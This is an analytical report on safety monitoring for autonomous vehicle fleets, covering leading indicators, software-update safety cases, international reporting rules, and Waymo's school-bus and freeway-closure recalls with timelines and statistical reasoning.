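A lagging indicator counts harm that has already happened, such as injuries. A leading indicator counts something that tends to precede harm, such as a near-collision or hard braking. The main advantage of leading indicators is that the events they count are far more common, so a company can detect a change after much less driving.

Suppose a company wants to know whether an update has doubled the rate of some event. It drives far enough to expect ten events at the old rate and raises an alarm if it sees 16 or more. The alarm will go off about 5% of the time if the rate hasn't changed and about 84% of the time if it has doubled. The table applies this rule to Waymo's crash rates and to two invented rates for leading indicators. The last two columns assume a fleet that drives 3.5 million miles a week.

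| Event | Old rate | Miles needed | Update on the whole fleet | Update on 1% of the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard braking (invented) | 1 per 1,000 miles | 10,000 | half an hour | 2 days |
| Near-collision (invented) | 1 per 20,000 miles | 200,000 | 10 hours | 6 weeks |
| Injury crash | 0.67 per million miles | 15 million | 4 weeks | 8 years |
| Airbag crash | 0.29 per million miles | 34 million | 10 weeks | 19 years |
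| Serious injury or death | 0.011 per million miles | 900 million | 5 years | 500 years |

The shortest times in the table are too optimistic, because half an hour of driving on a dry afternoon doesn't include rain or the school run. The longest times are a more serious problem, because a company that updates its software every few weeks can't tell from deaths and serious injuries whether a particular version is more dangerous. A small trial can't even measure its rate of injury crashes.

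Leading indicators are useful only if they precede harm. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the European Commission tested several on recordings of American volunteers driving their own cars, which included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. When a crash and a stretch of normal driving were chosen at random, the distance to the vehicle ahead ranked the crash as more dangerous about 88% of the time, compared with about 83% for time to collision, which also takes account of speed. However, these results concern human drivers, and recognising a crash in a recording is easier than forecasting a fleet's crash rate.

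A leading indicator can also worsen when safety improves. If an update lets the vehicle detect pedestrians it used to miss, the vehicle will brake hard more often but hit fewer people. Crashes with overlooked objects may also occur without any near-collisions beforehand. A jump in near-collisions after an update is therefore a good reason to stop the release, but an unchanged rate is weak evidence that the update is safe.

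### Why each update reopens the safety case

Most of the evidence in a safety case concerns a particular version of the software. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) uses a method in which engineers list reasons why a claim might be false, called "defeaters", and either answer each one or accept it as residual risk. An update is a defeater for every claim that relied on the replaced software. The old test results may still hold for the new version, but engineers have to show that they do.

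How much work it takes to update a safety case depends on what has changed. A corrected speed limit in the map affects few claims, but a retrained end-to-end network may affect all of them, because engineers can't identify any part of the driving that the retraining did not change. Chen and colleagues add that people mostly maintain safety cases by hand, which is slow and produces inconsistencies when the system changes quickly.

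Engineers usually check an update by regression testing, in which they run the new version through the scenarios that the old version passed. This works well for catching damage to known abilities. If an update causes failures in one out of every 50,000 situations like those in the test set, a run of 100,000 independent scenarios has an 86% chance of including at least one failure. But the test cannot detect failures that occur only in situations the set leaves out, however many scenarios it contains.

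Regression tests also become less useful with repeated use, because engineers who adjust the software until it passes a fixed set of tests may fit it to that set. This seems to have happened with the lidar detector that did much worse on hidden objects. A company can reduce this problem by hiding some scenarios from its developers and replacing them regularly. It should also add a scenario for every new failure, and variations of it, since a single recording shows only whether the vehicle can now handle that event.

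Two further checks use current traffic instead of old scenarios. In "shadow mode", the new software runs in the vehicle without controlling it, and engineers study the moments when its decisions differ from those of the old software. This exposes the new version to objects that have only recently appeared on the streets. But other road users are reacting to the old version's driving, so shadow mode can't show what would have happened if the new version had been in control.

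In a staged release, the new version controls a few vehicles first, perhaps with safety drivers, and then more. This limits the damage from a bad update but leaves the old fault in the remaining vehicles for longer. Suppose a fleet drives 3.5 million miles a week and a known fault injures someone every 10 million miles. If the company takes four weeks to release the repair, vehicles running the old software will drive up to 14 million miles and cause about 1.4 injuries. If the company updates every vehicle at once and the repair introduces a fault that injures people five times as often, that fault will cause about 1.75 injuries in the first week. A quick release is safer if faulty repairs are rare and the company can detect and reverse them within days. The company can't safely assume either when it makes an unfamiliar change to a whole network.

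Regulators also have to decide which updates need a new approval. The EU regulation requires an identification number for the software that matters to the approval, so an authority can tell which version it assessed. Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* notes that the UN rules are based on the assumption that no vehicle changes its driving by learning on the road, which means each change arrives as a separate version. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the Netherlands has suggested auditing how a company manages its AI so that updated models would not need re-approval, and the UN group has listed thresholds for system updates as a topic for its next phase. The group's proposals are due by January 2029.

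### Legal duties in December 2026

The rules differ in what a company must report, how quickly, and who can take its vehicles off the road. ISO/TS 5083:2025, a technical specification for the design, verification and validation of an ADS, is voluntary. Chen and colleagues describe it as an overarching framework for Levels 3 and 4 that builds on the older safety standards. It can guide a careful company, but it doesn't give any authority the power to demand a report or stop a fleet.

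EU Regulation 2022/1426 sets some of the most specific reporting duties. The manufacturer must notify the authorities "without delay" of a critical occurrence, which is a collision that happens while the automated driving system is engaged and leaves someone needing medical assistance, sets off an airbag or causes damage above a threshold. It has one month to report certain other problems that it needs to remedy, such as the vehicle driving outside its operational design domain or failing to reach a safe stop when necessary. It must also submit a yearly report, with rates per hour or per kilometre.

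Two of the regulation's provisions bear directly on unknown unknowns. When a manufacturer modifies its vehicles to remove a newly discovered, unreasonable risk, its one-month report must describe any scenario the manufacturer had not anticipated. Its yearly report must show that safety in service is consistent with the assessment made before the vehicle went on the market. This second requirement is more demanding if the assessment forecast a rate, because the manufacturer would have to explain a worse one, than if it argued only in general terms, which would be hard to contradict.

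These duties still apply to relatively few vehicles. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) made unlimited production possible only for automated valet parking, at up to 30 km/h. Robotaxis remain under the small-series scheme, which limits each vehicle type to 1,500 registrations per year.

The draft UN regulation would spread similar duties more widely, but it cannot take effect before 30 January 2027, six months after the United Nations notified governments. Bennett Jones summarises the duties as prompt reports of critical events, follow-up reports within 30 days where required, and yearly safety data. According to UN News, the manufacturer also needs an audited safety management system for the whole life of the ADS. The vehicles must record safety-relevant data, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation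 on automated driving systems*. The companion global technical regulation takes effect in countries such as the United States and China only through their own rules.

US federal rules require companies to report crashes and safety defects separately. Under the crash-reporting order that NHTSA amended in June 2025, companies have five days to report the more serious crashes, such as those that kill someone, send someone to hospital or set off an airbag. They report lesser crashes monthly if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000. Under recall law, a manufacturer must file a report within five working days of deciding that a safety defect exists. Because the deadline runs from that decision, Waymo's recall over chains and gates could come more than two years after the first collision on NHTSA's list.

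NHTSA can investigate a defect and order a recall, but it doesn't issue or withdraw operating permits for robotaxi companies. It has begun to update its voluntary guidance, and the new version may include chapters on remote assistance and continuous monitoring. GlobalAutoRegs reports that comments are open until 31 July 2027.

California does issue permits, which gives it more immediate power. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) can suspend a company's permit or restrict where its vehicles drive, as it did with Cruise in 2023 and with Waymo's freeway service in November 2026. The Public Utilities Commission separately controls permits to carry passengers. A long-standing state rule gives companies that test automated vehicles ten days to report a collision. Revised rules that the DMV proposed in 2025 would also require reports on hard braking and on vehicles that get stuck in traffic,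 which would give regulators leading indicators as well as crash reports.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes an "authorised self-driving entity" responsible for how a vehicle drives, and a licensed operator responsible for journeys without a driver. Ministers will be able to vary, suspend or withdraw an authorisation, and they must monitor the overall performance of automated vehicles. Independent inspectors can investigate incidents without assigning blame. The Act also makes it a crime to withhold safety information or give false information in certain circumstances. Much of the Act is not yet in force, and later regulations will set the detailed reporting duties and deadlines.

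China uses both ministry rules and local permits. Under national trial rules from 2021, companies that test or demonstrate automated vehicles must report a crash within 24 hours if it kills or seriously injures someone or wrecks a vehicle. They must also submit a written analysis within five working days of the official finding on who was responsible. In a 2025 notice, two national agencies required manufacturers to file software updates with the government before sending them to vehicles. Local authorities can suspend a test or service.

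| Rules | Who reports | Main deadline | Who can stop operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/TS 5083:2025 | nobody, unless a law or contract requires it | none | the company itself |
| Draft UN regulation | manufacturer | promptly for critical events, then yearly | the authority that granted the approval, by withdrawing it |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | manufacturer | without delay, one month or yearly | approval and market authorities; member states for local services |
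| UK Act of 2024 | authorised entity and licensed operator | left to later regulations | ministers |
| US federal rules | companies named in the order; manufacturer for recalls | five days for serious crashes; five working days for defects | NHTSA can order a recall but has no permit to suspend |
| California | permit holder | ten days for collisions in testing | the DMV and the Public Utilities Commission |
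| China | company running the test or service | 24 hours for the worst crashes | local authorities |

Most of the deadlines start with a crash or a confirmed defect, so companies hold most of the earlier warnings, such as near-collisions, late detections and unanswered requests for help. They usually decide for themselves when these warnings justify a pause. A regulator that sees only crashes has to wait until vehicles have driven roughly the distances in the lower rows of the mileage table.

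### Cost, secrecy and consent

Monitoring is expensive, and much of the cost doesn't depend on fleet size. If reviewers, data storage and repeated testing cost $50 million a year, that is about 27 cents a mile for a fleet driving 184 million miles a year, and $10 a mile for one driving 5 million. Strict duties could therefore drive small companies out of the market, but exempting them is a problem because small fleets take the longest to reveal a dangerous fault. Sharing information between companies would help more than exemptions. If one company's vehicle collided with a chain, for example, the others could test theirs in the same situation. UN officials have made provisions for exchanging "scenario-relevant information" a priority for 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

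Companies also object that detailed reports give away trade secrets, while critics object that secret reports leave the public dependent on the company and its regulator. Both have a point. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UN working group has drafted guidance on confidentiality and publication. Much of the conflict disappears if companies publish results instead of designs. If a fleet had 34 late detections when its safety case allowed 20, a competitor would learn little from those figures, but an outside statistician could use them to check the company's decision. The company would have to publish the threshold beforehand and report the mileage of each software version; otherwise, it could choose a flattering comparison later.

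The hardest objection to answer is that monitoring turns the public into test subjects, including pedestrians who never agreed to take part. A common reply is that every new product meets some conditions for the first time in service, and that delaying release also leads to deaths, as Kalra and Groves argued. This is a fair defence of releasing a vehicle when there is already good evidence that it is safe, but it doesn't excuse a company that tests less because it expects to catch faults later. Koopman observes that aviation would never have become as safe as it is by waiting for crashes before fixing problems.

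Medical trials handle a similar problem with stopping rules, which are set in advance and applied by people who don't profit from continuing. A robotaxi company could similarly file its thresholds with a regulator before each major update and agree to withdraw the update if the fleet crosses one. This would limit what the company could do without consent, though it would not amount to consent. None of the rules in the table clearly requires this yet. FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) calls the UN regulations the beginning of an evolving framework, not a "definitive validation" of the technology.

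## What happened after fixes were released

Monitoring and updates can make up for gaps in a scenario set only if the updates work. Two of Waymo's recalls, one over school buses and one over closed freeway lanes, are useful tests of this because similar incidents continued after the company released software fixes. Waymo had to give dates for most of its steps in federal filings, so outsiders can follow each fault from the first known event.

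### An update that made vehicles leave school buses too early

When an American school bus stops to let children on or off, it flashes red lights and extends a stop arm, and other drivers must wait. Waymo's ADS was designed to wait too, and to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. In a software release dated 20 August 2025, Waymo changed how the ADS predicts what other road users will do. With the new predictions, the ADS sometimes calculated that its own vehicle, while waiting for a school bus, was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. It then drove on to clear the way while the lights were still flashing or the stop arm was still out.

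According to Waymo's recall filing, the features for priority vehicles existed before the release and caused this behaviour only after the predictions changed. The hazard arose from how these two parts of the software worked together, so engineers could have tested the new predictions thoroughly without finding it. A test that ended once the vehicle had stopped for the bus would also have missed it.

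| Date | Event | Days since first known event |
|---|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Date of the new release | −33 |
| Mid-September | Waymo installs it widely | about −7 |
| 22 September | First known event | 0 |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation | 25 |
| 30 October | Waymo decides on an urgent repair | 38 |
| 5 November | First vehicles receive the repair | 44 |
| 17 November | All 3,067 vehicles have the repair | 56 |
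| 10 December | Waymo files the recall | 79 |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a query about the repair | 410 |

Waymo credits its field monitoring with finding the event of 22 September but doesn't say when staff noticed it. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) cites a media report of what was probably the same event, in Atlanta on the same day. The vehicle came out of a side street, stopped beside the bus, then drove around its front and along its left side, close to children who were getting off. It is unclear whether Waymo's staff or the media noticed the event first.

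Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while studying "increased rates" of vehicles passing school buses. An increase implies that vehicles had passed some buses before, presumably for other reasons. NHTSA also thought there had probably been earlier incidents.

Waymo's new software took almost four weeks to go from its release date to wide use, but a staged release of that length could easily have missed the fault. The company later linked 12 traffic citations to the fault, all from the 51 days between 25 September and 14 November. If 5% of the fleet had run the software for 26 days and drawn citations at the same rate per vehicle, the expected number of citations would have been 0.3, with a 74% chance of no citations at all.

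The filing mentions no limit on where or when the vehicles could drive while engineers prepared the repair. NHTSA reports that the fleet drove two million miles a week that autumn. At that rate, it drove about 16 million miles in the 56 days between the first known event and the end of the repair.

### School buses after the repair

*Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses* (Shepardson, 2025) reports that Waymo believed the November updates had meaningfully improved its vehicles' performance. The school district in Austin, Texas, disagreed. It counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, including five after a 5 November letter in which Waymo had reassured the district about its software updates. In one of the five, the vehicle drove past the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

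Those five violations are weaker evidence against the repair than they seem, because it didn't reach the last vehicles until 17 November and some of the vehicles involved may still have had the old software. CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school-bus passings in Texas* reports another violation in Austin on 1 December, after all the vehicles had been repaired.

The district also tried to help Waymo collect examples. According to School Transportation News, it lent the company seven buses for a four-hour test with two Waymo cars, but two or three more violations followed. A staged test can show engineers what the district's lights and stop arms look like from different angles. But in the fault Waymo had described, the vehicles recognised the bus and had stopped or were stopping, then drove on because of how they judged other traffic. That situation is much harder to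 stage.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of an incident on 12 January 2026 that had yet another cause. An empty Waymo vehicle approached a school bus from the opposite direction on an undivided street in Austin and was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", although the bus's lights were flashing and both stop arms were out, and the vehicle drove past.

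This incident fails the fourth of Koopman's conditions for remote assistance, that the assistant seldom makes a dangerous mistake. The November repair stopped the ADS from ranking the need to clear the way above the need to stay put. Even if the repair worked perfectly, it would not have prevented this violation, because the ADS waited, sent the remote assistant a reasonable question and received a wrong answer. The NTSB is still investigating this incident and similar ones in Austin.

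On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles. A recall query investigates whether a recall's remedy was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the repair was complete. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that a query is not a finding that the repair failed, and that NHTSA keeps the total incident count confidential.

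If "most" of the incidents came after the repair, the repair could have worked well or done nothing, depending on how far the fleet drove before and after it. The fleet drove roughly 18 million miles in the nine or so weeks that the faulty release was in wide use before the repair was complete. Perhaps 38 school weeks passed between the repair and the query, in which the fleet would have driven 133 million miles at 3.5 million miles a week. If the repair had made no difference, about 88% of the incidents would have come after it. If the true share was 60%, the incident rate per mile had fallen by about 80%.

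But NHTSA may have stopped counting long before it opened the query. If its count ended in January 2026, after about 20 million miles of driving in school weeks, the same 60% would mean the rate had risen by about a third. The public can't tell which is closer to the truth without the number of incidents and their dates.

In reply to the query, Waymo said that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. At the previous autumn's rate, it would have received about 33 citations in the roughly 20 school weeks between the start of April and the query. If Waymo's statement is complete, its vehicles now behave much better around school buses. The statement also suggests that citations continued for about four months after the repair.

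Waymo and NHTSA may both be right because they are counting different things. In its filing, Waymo defines the defect by its cause, an unnecessary attempt to clear the way. NHTSA is looking at every reported pass, whatever the cause. A child crossing the street is in the same danger either way, so NHTSA's count is the better measure of whether the problem is over.

### Vehicles in closed freeway lanes

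The freeway recall went through more rounds of repair. The dates up to June come from Waymo's amended filing of July 2026, and most of the later dates come from press accounts of its second filing.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since first event |
|---|---|---|
| 11 April | One vehicle enters a closed stretch in Phoenix | 0 |
| 19 April | Five more do so | 8 |
| 20 April | Waymo's safety committee begins meetings that lead to freeway restrictions | 9 |
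| 18 May | Seven vehicles enter closed lanes near San Francisco | 37 |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving again | 38 |
| 16 June | First vehicles receive the repair | 66 |
| 25 June | Freeway driving begins to resume | 75 |
| 29 June | All vehicles have the repair | 79 |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more events | 173 to 209 |
| 9 November | Three more vehicles enter closed lanes | 212 |
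| 11 November | California bars Waymo from its freeways | 214 |
| 19 November | Waymo files a second recall, for 4,488 vehicles | 222 |

In Phoenix, the vehicles had driven past ramp-closure signs into pre-planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had measures in place that included "improved awareness and response to freeway closures". Near San Francisco, the vehicles entered a closed lane from the open lane next to it by driving between the cones. A better list of closed ramps would have helped in Phoenix but not necessarily near San Francisco. The April measures seem to have addressed the kind of incident Waymo had already seen, but not closed lanes in general.

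The June repair addressed more of that class. Waymo says it improves recognition of construction zones, gives higher priority to avoiding them, and slows the vehicle when the ADS detects that it may be in one.

According to Rivers, the second filing lists eight events from 1 October to 6 November and three on 9 November. The reason the June repair didn't prevent them is not public. The second recall also covers Waymo's sixth-generation system, which was not part of the first, so some of the vehicles involved may have been of that newer type. By the end of November, Waymo had no final remedy and was keeping its vehicles off freeways instead.

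The thirteen spring entries happened on three days. If the vehicles that entered on the same day met the same closure, there were only about three separate failures, some of which were repeated by other vehicles running the same software. A safety committee that meets the next morning is too late to prevent repeat entries on the same day. To prevent them, the first entry would have to trigger a warning to the rest of the fleet within minutes.

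The sources differ on when freeway service resumed. Waymo's filing gives 25 June, while Sataua reports in Fortune that rides returned gradually from late July. Both could be true if the vehicles first went back without paying passengers. The filing is the better source for when vehicles returned to the freeway because it is Waymo's formal report to its regulator.

Depending on the date, the fleet had between nine and fourteen weeks on freeways before the next listed event. A gradual return means fewer miles, so this gap could have looked like success even if the repair had changed nothing. In the spring, there had been three days with entries in a little over five weeks, or one about every 13 days. At that rate, the chance of 14 weeks without one is less than 1 in 2,000. Waymo doesn't publish its monthly freeway mileage, but if the fleet drove only a tenth as far on freeways as in the spring,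 that chance would have been 46% without any effect from the repair.

The November dates conflict as well. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) cites the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) for three entries on Route 101 on 5 November, but the three in the filing are dated 9 November. These may be two different groups, with the first already included in the filing's eight, or one of the dates may be wrong. The difference matters because Waymo updated its software on 6 November to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the filing as quoted by Wilkins. If there were entries on 9 November, this measure failed within three days, but any on 5 November happened before the update and can't be used to judge it.

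The DMV's ban took effect on 11 November. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the department blamed "recurring incursions" into active construction zones despite Waymo's corrective actions and restrictions, and also cited the vehicle that tried to get past a police traffic break. Waymo then suspended driverless freeway trips in its other markets but kept testing there with specialists behind the wheel. According to Sataua, the ban will last until the company satisfies regulators that its vehicles recognise and safely handle hazards such as roadworks and emergency vehicles.

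### Partial and complete restrictions

Waymo restricted freeway driving the day after the San Francisco entries. The first vehicles received new software 28 days after the restriction, and the last ones 41 days after it. Narrowing the ODD was much faster than changing the software, but only the complete restrictions clearly worked.

Keeping vehicles off freeways prevents them from entering closed freeway lanes, and the company can enforce that limit with a map, however workers place their cones. A partial restriction, such as avoiding planned construction zones, requires the company to know where the danger is at every moment. In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, written after the first freeway recall, Koopman argues that such restrictions are hard to make work because "the world has a way of catching you by surprise". He says Waymo kept operating after quick fixes for three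 hazards (flooding, school buses and construction zones) and then had more incidents with each.

Events the following autumn support his view on freeways, and the vehicle stranded in Atlanta had already shown the same weakness in Waymo's limits for flooding. But he groups together rather different measures. The school-bus repair was a software change that didn't restrict where the vehicles drove.

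Koopman also asks whether end-to-end machine learning has made Waymo's software harder to repair. The school-bus filing is slight evidence that it hasn't, because Waymo's engineers traced the fault to a particular change in how the ADS predicted other road users' behaviour. They needed at most 38 days from the first known event to find the cause and develop a fix. The freeway filings have too little detail about the cause to tell.

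Complete restrictions are not always practical. A robotaxi company can avoid freeways, but school buses stop on residential streets throughout a city. Waymo could have prevented most of the violations by suspending its service while school buses were running, but those hours include some of its busiest. During a suspension, many of its passengers would have travelled in cars with human drivers, who have more injury crashes per mile than Waymo's vehicles and also pass school buses illegally. Whether a suspension would have made children safer depends on how Waymo's vehicles and human drivers compare around school buses, and there are no public figures on that.

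### The case that monitoring worked

A more favourable reading is that Waymo found both faults before anybody was hurt. Its engineers identified the school-bus behaviour in October, the whole fleet had the repair within two months of the first known event, and the company reported no collisions. Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones* reports no collisions or injuries from the spring freeway entries, and Claims Journal reports none from those in the autumn. On this view, the traffic violations were leading indicators that gave the company time to correct the faults.

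Waymo can also argue that human drivers make the same mistake. On the morning when the remote assistant gave the wrong answer, one Waymo and five vehicles driven by people passed the bus. Waymo says its updated system does better than human drivers around school buses, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. That is plausible, but the company has published no comparison that outsiders could check, as they can check its crash rates.

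The absence of collisions is reassuring, but it is limited evidence of safety. With no collisions in 24 freeway entries, the chance of a collision per entry could still be as high as 12%, at the same 95% confidence level as before. For the 19 violations in Austin, the limit is about 15%. Both limits would be higher if vehicles that entered together faced similar conditions. Waymo argues that its vehicles could still detect and avoid people while passing a bus, which probably makes the true risk far lower, but the collision count alone is not enough to confirm that.

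Much of the monitoring also came from outside the company. Austin's school buses carry cameras that record vehicles passing an extended stop arm, so the district could count violations without relying on Waymo's sensors or on its choice of which recordings to keep. This solves the problem described earlier, that a vehicle can't log a hazard it never detected. But few other hazards are filmed this way, so companies will probably notice most other faults later than this one.

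In both cases, people noticed the fault within weeks, but repairing it was difficult. Monitoring helped here too, because it showed that the incidents were continuing. But the public was exposed to the hazard again while the company found out whether its repair had worked.

### Repairs that seem to have held

The school bus and freeway cases are useful to study because the incidents recurred after repairs, but for the same reason they can't show how often repairs fail. To estimate that, a researcher would need records of every repair a company had made, including those too minor for a recall, with the number of encounters and failures before and after each one. No robotaxi company publishes this data. Waymo may be worse than its competitors at making repairs that last, or its failures may just be better documented.

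Some of Waymo's repairs appear to have lasted. The American Bazaar's *Waymo recalls nearly 4000 robotaxis over risk of entering highway construction zones* (2026) lists the company's six recalls up to June 2026. One was over telephone poles and another was over gates and chains, and neither problem seems to have led to a second recall.

The record on gates and chains is more informative because the earlier collisions give a rate for comparison. Waymo's vehicles had 16 known collisions with such barriers in about 50 million driverless miles by the end of 2024. By June 2026 they had driven roughly another 220 million miles, and at the old rate they would have had about 70 more collisions. Companies no longer have to report every minor scrape, so a few could have gone unnoticed, but a regulator that had already investigated the problem would probably have noticed 70. The repair therefore probably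 removed most of the risk, though the absence of a recall can't show that it removed all of it.

Cruise's fix after its March 2023 bus collision can't be judged in the same way, because California suspended the company's driverless permits seven months later. That left little time for the fault to recur.

One possible reason for the difference is that a vehicle that has detected a gate or a chain only has to avoid hitting it. At a school bus or a closed lane, the ADS also has to weigh stopping or staying out against another aim, such as clearing the way or avoiding a different hazard. Waymo's filings on both describe a wrong priority. An engineer who corrects the priority in one situation may leave it wrong in a similar one or make it wrong in another. The flood recall also fits this pattern, since the vehicle had to judge whether the water was shallow enough to cross. But a handful of recalls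 from one company is far too few to test this explanation.
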